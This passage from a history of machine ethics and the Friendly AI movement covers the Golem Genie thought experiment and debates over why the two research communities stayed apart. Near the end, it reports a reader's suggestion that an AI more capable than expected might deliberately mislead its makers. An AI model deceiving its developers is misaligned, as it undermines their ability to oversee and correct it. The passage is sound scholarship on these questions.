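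The philosopher Steve Torrance, who had presented a paper at the 2005 symposium, cited *Creating Friendly AI* in 2012 and wrote that the possibility of highly autonomous AI made work on machine ethics more urgent. James Moor, whose four kinds of ethical machine had become standard in academic machine ethics, helped edit a 2012 collection on the Singularity in which the Institute's researchers published their main criticism of machine ethics.

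### The Institute's case against machine ethics

That criticism had begun three years earlier, at a conference on computing and philosophy. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) argued that machine ethicists relied on assumptions suited to the near future, namely that researchers would develop their machines gradually and that the machines would operate in a society run by people. These assumptions made it much easier to design an acceptable machine, but they might not hold for an AI at least as capable as a person.

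Their second paper at the same conference, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), built on the work of Wallach, Allen and Smit, who had treated disagreement among consequentialist theories as a serious challenge. Consequentialists judge actions by their results but leave many details open. Suppose one policy gives ten people a welfare of 8 each and another gives twenty people 5 each. The second has a higher total, 100 against 80, but a lower average. A programmer has to decide which figure the machine should maximize, and people's intuitions conflict.

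Shulman and colleagues also compared a machine that follows such a theory with a person who believes in it. Unlike the machine, the person has ordinary sympathies and will usually ignore the theory if it recommends something monstrous. Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics would need to draw on moral psychology to succeed fully. This was advice to the field, and both papers used its vocabulary and addressed its problems.

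Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, made a broader attack in the collection that Moor helped edit. They imagined an unstoppable genie that would return in fifty years, ask for a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told. It is dangerous because it has enough power to achieve its goals in ways nobody expects, but no common sense about what its instructions mean. They then considered what would happen if someone gave it the theories philosophers defend.

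- If it has to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one very pleasant experience.
- If it has to minimize suffering, it can painlessly kill everyone.
- If it has to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.
- If it has to follow rules, the rules may conflict or fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule against harming people gives no answer when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

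The last of these was a criticism of rule-following machines like the one Thomas Powers had proposed in the 2006 special issue. Muehlhauser and Helm also quoted the Andersons' remark that there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine. The Andersons had meant that ethicists should make their theories more precise, but Muehlhauser and Helm saw precision as part of the danger, because a powerful machine would carry out a precise theory even where the theory was wrong.

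The argument is strong against giving a complete moral theory to an all-powerful machine, but the Andersons proposed machines only for limited domains in which ethicists agree. A genie with MedEthEx's principle would have nothing to enforce outside a few kinds of medical choice. The thought experiment does show that success in a small domain is no reason to extend the same method to a machine with unlimited power.

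Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions, a family that includes Coherent Extrapolated Volition, but they still called this machine ethics. In a 2012 paper, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that attempts to have machines make ethical decisions were misguided, and that engineers should instead develop systems able to prove that they remain safe even while improving themselves. Yet Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) listed Friendly AI and machine ethics together, among eleven names for work on the ethics and safety of advanced machines.

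Miles Brundage reviewed both lines of work in 2014. He concluded that machine ethics might make good behaviour more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it, because ethics is unsettled, computers have limits and the world is complicated. He also thought that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. These conclusions applied to the Singularity Institute's proposals as well as the Andersons'.

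### Why they stayed apart

The best-supported explanation, because people on both sides gave it, is that the two groups expected different machines. Allen and Wallach wrote that the groups had formed around different expectations, and Shulman and colleagues thought that machine ethics suited the near future but might not suit what came later. The disagreement affected what people considered useful work. Under the LessWrong post, one reader agreed with Allen and Wallach and suggested studying an AI of less than human intelligence before trying to make a more advanced one safe. Another answered that the findings might not apply to a more intelligent system, and that an AI cleverer than expected might deliberately mislead its makers.

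Different attitudes to ethical theory explain less. The Andersons told AI researchers to defer to ethicists, while Muehlhauser and Helm thought that no existing theory was fit to implement. But Wallach and Allen also concluded in *Moral Machines* that top-down theories were unworkable for real-time decisions, and they distrusted attempts to reduce ethics to one consistent set of principles. Muehlhauser and Helm could have cited them in support on this point. Muehlhauser and Helm's criticism also came too late to explain the missing citations of 2006 to 2008.

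Publishing venues probably affected how far the two groups read each other, though nobody in either group seems to have given them as a reason. Machine ethicists met at AI and philosophy conferences and wrote for journals, whereas Yudkowsky published through his own institute and argued on mailing lists. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled that he entered the field after finding the question on a leading AI researcher's list of topics where philosophers could help, just when an AI journal had invited him to write an article, so he could start work on it without meeting anyone interested in the Singularity.

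Publishing outside the journals did not always keep work from being cited, though. The 2008 paper by Wallach, Allen and Smit cites Christopher Lang's essay on machines that never stop searching for better ethics, which Lang had posted on a university website. Wallach also accepted invitations to speak to transhumanists.

The effect of academic standing is harder to separate from that of subject matter. Yudkowsky had no university post, and some academics may have ignored him for that reason, but none left a statement saying so. Hibbard worked at a university, but the symposium still rejected his paper after at least one reviewer criticized its claims. From 2009, the Institute's researchers presented their ideas at academic conferences and in edited books. Yudkowsky wrote a handbook chapter with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers near-term AI,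 the safety of AI approaching human intelligence, and the moral status of machines. Torrance and others began to respond in print shortly after this change of venue. This fits the idea that venue and standing mattered, but interest in advanced AI was also growing.

### Citations in later work

Machine ethics researchers could still misattribute the other group's work many years later. Tolmeijer and colleagues, in their 2020 survey of ethical machines, credited the term "Friendly AI" to Yampolskiy, although Yudkowsky had used it in the title of his 2001 book. They also left the term out of their search of eight databases because they thought it described theoretical approaches. The omission probably made little difference to the results, since the survey excluded complete books and purely theoretical work. But the misattribution suggests that experts on machine ethics did not know Yudkowsky's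 proposal well.

No published study appears to measure how often researchers who align language models cite MedEthEx, GenEth or the other early systems. Individual works show a few connections. Delphi's builders called their project machine ethics and started from the same Rawls essay as the Andersons. Tennant and colleagues kept the division between top-down and bottom-up methods. Inverse constitutional AI resembles GenEth, but researchers can arrive at a similar method without reading the earlier work.
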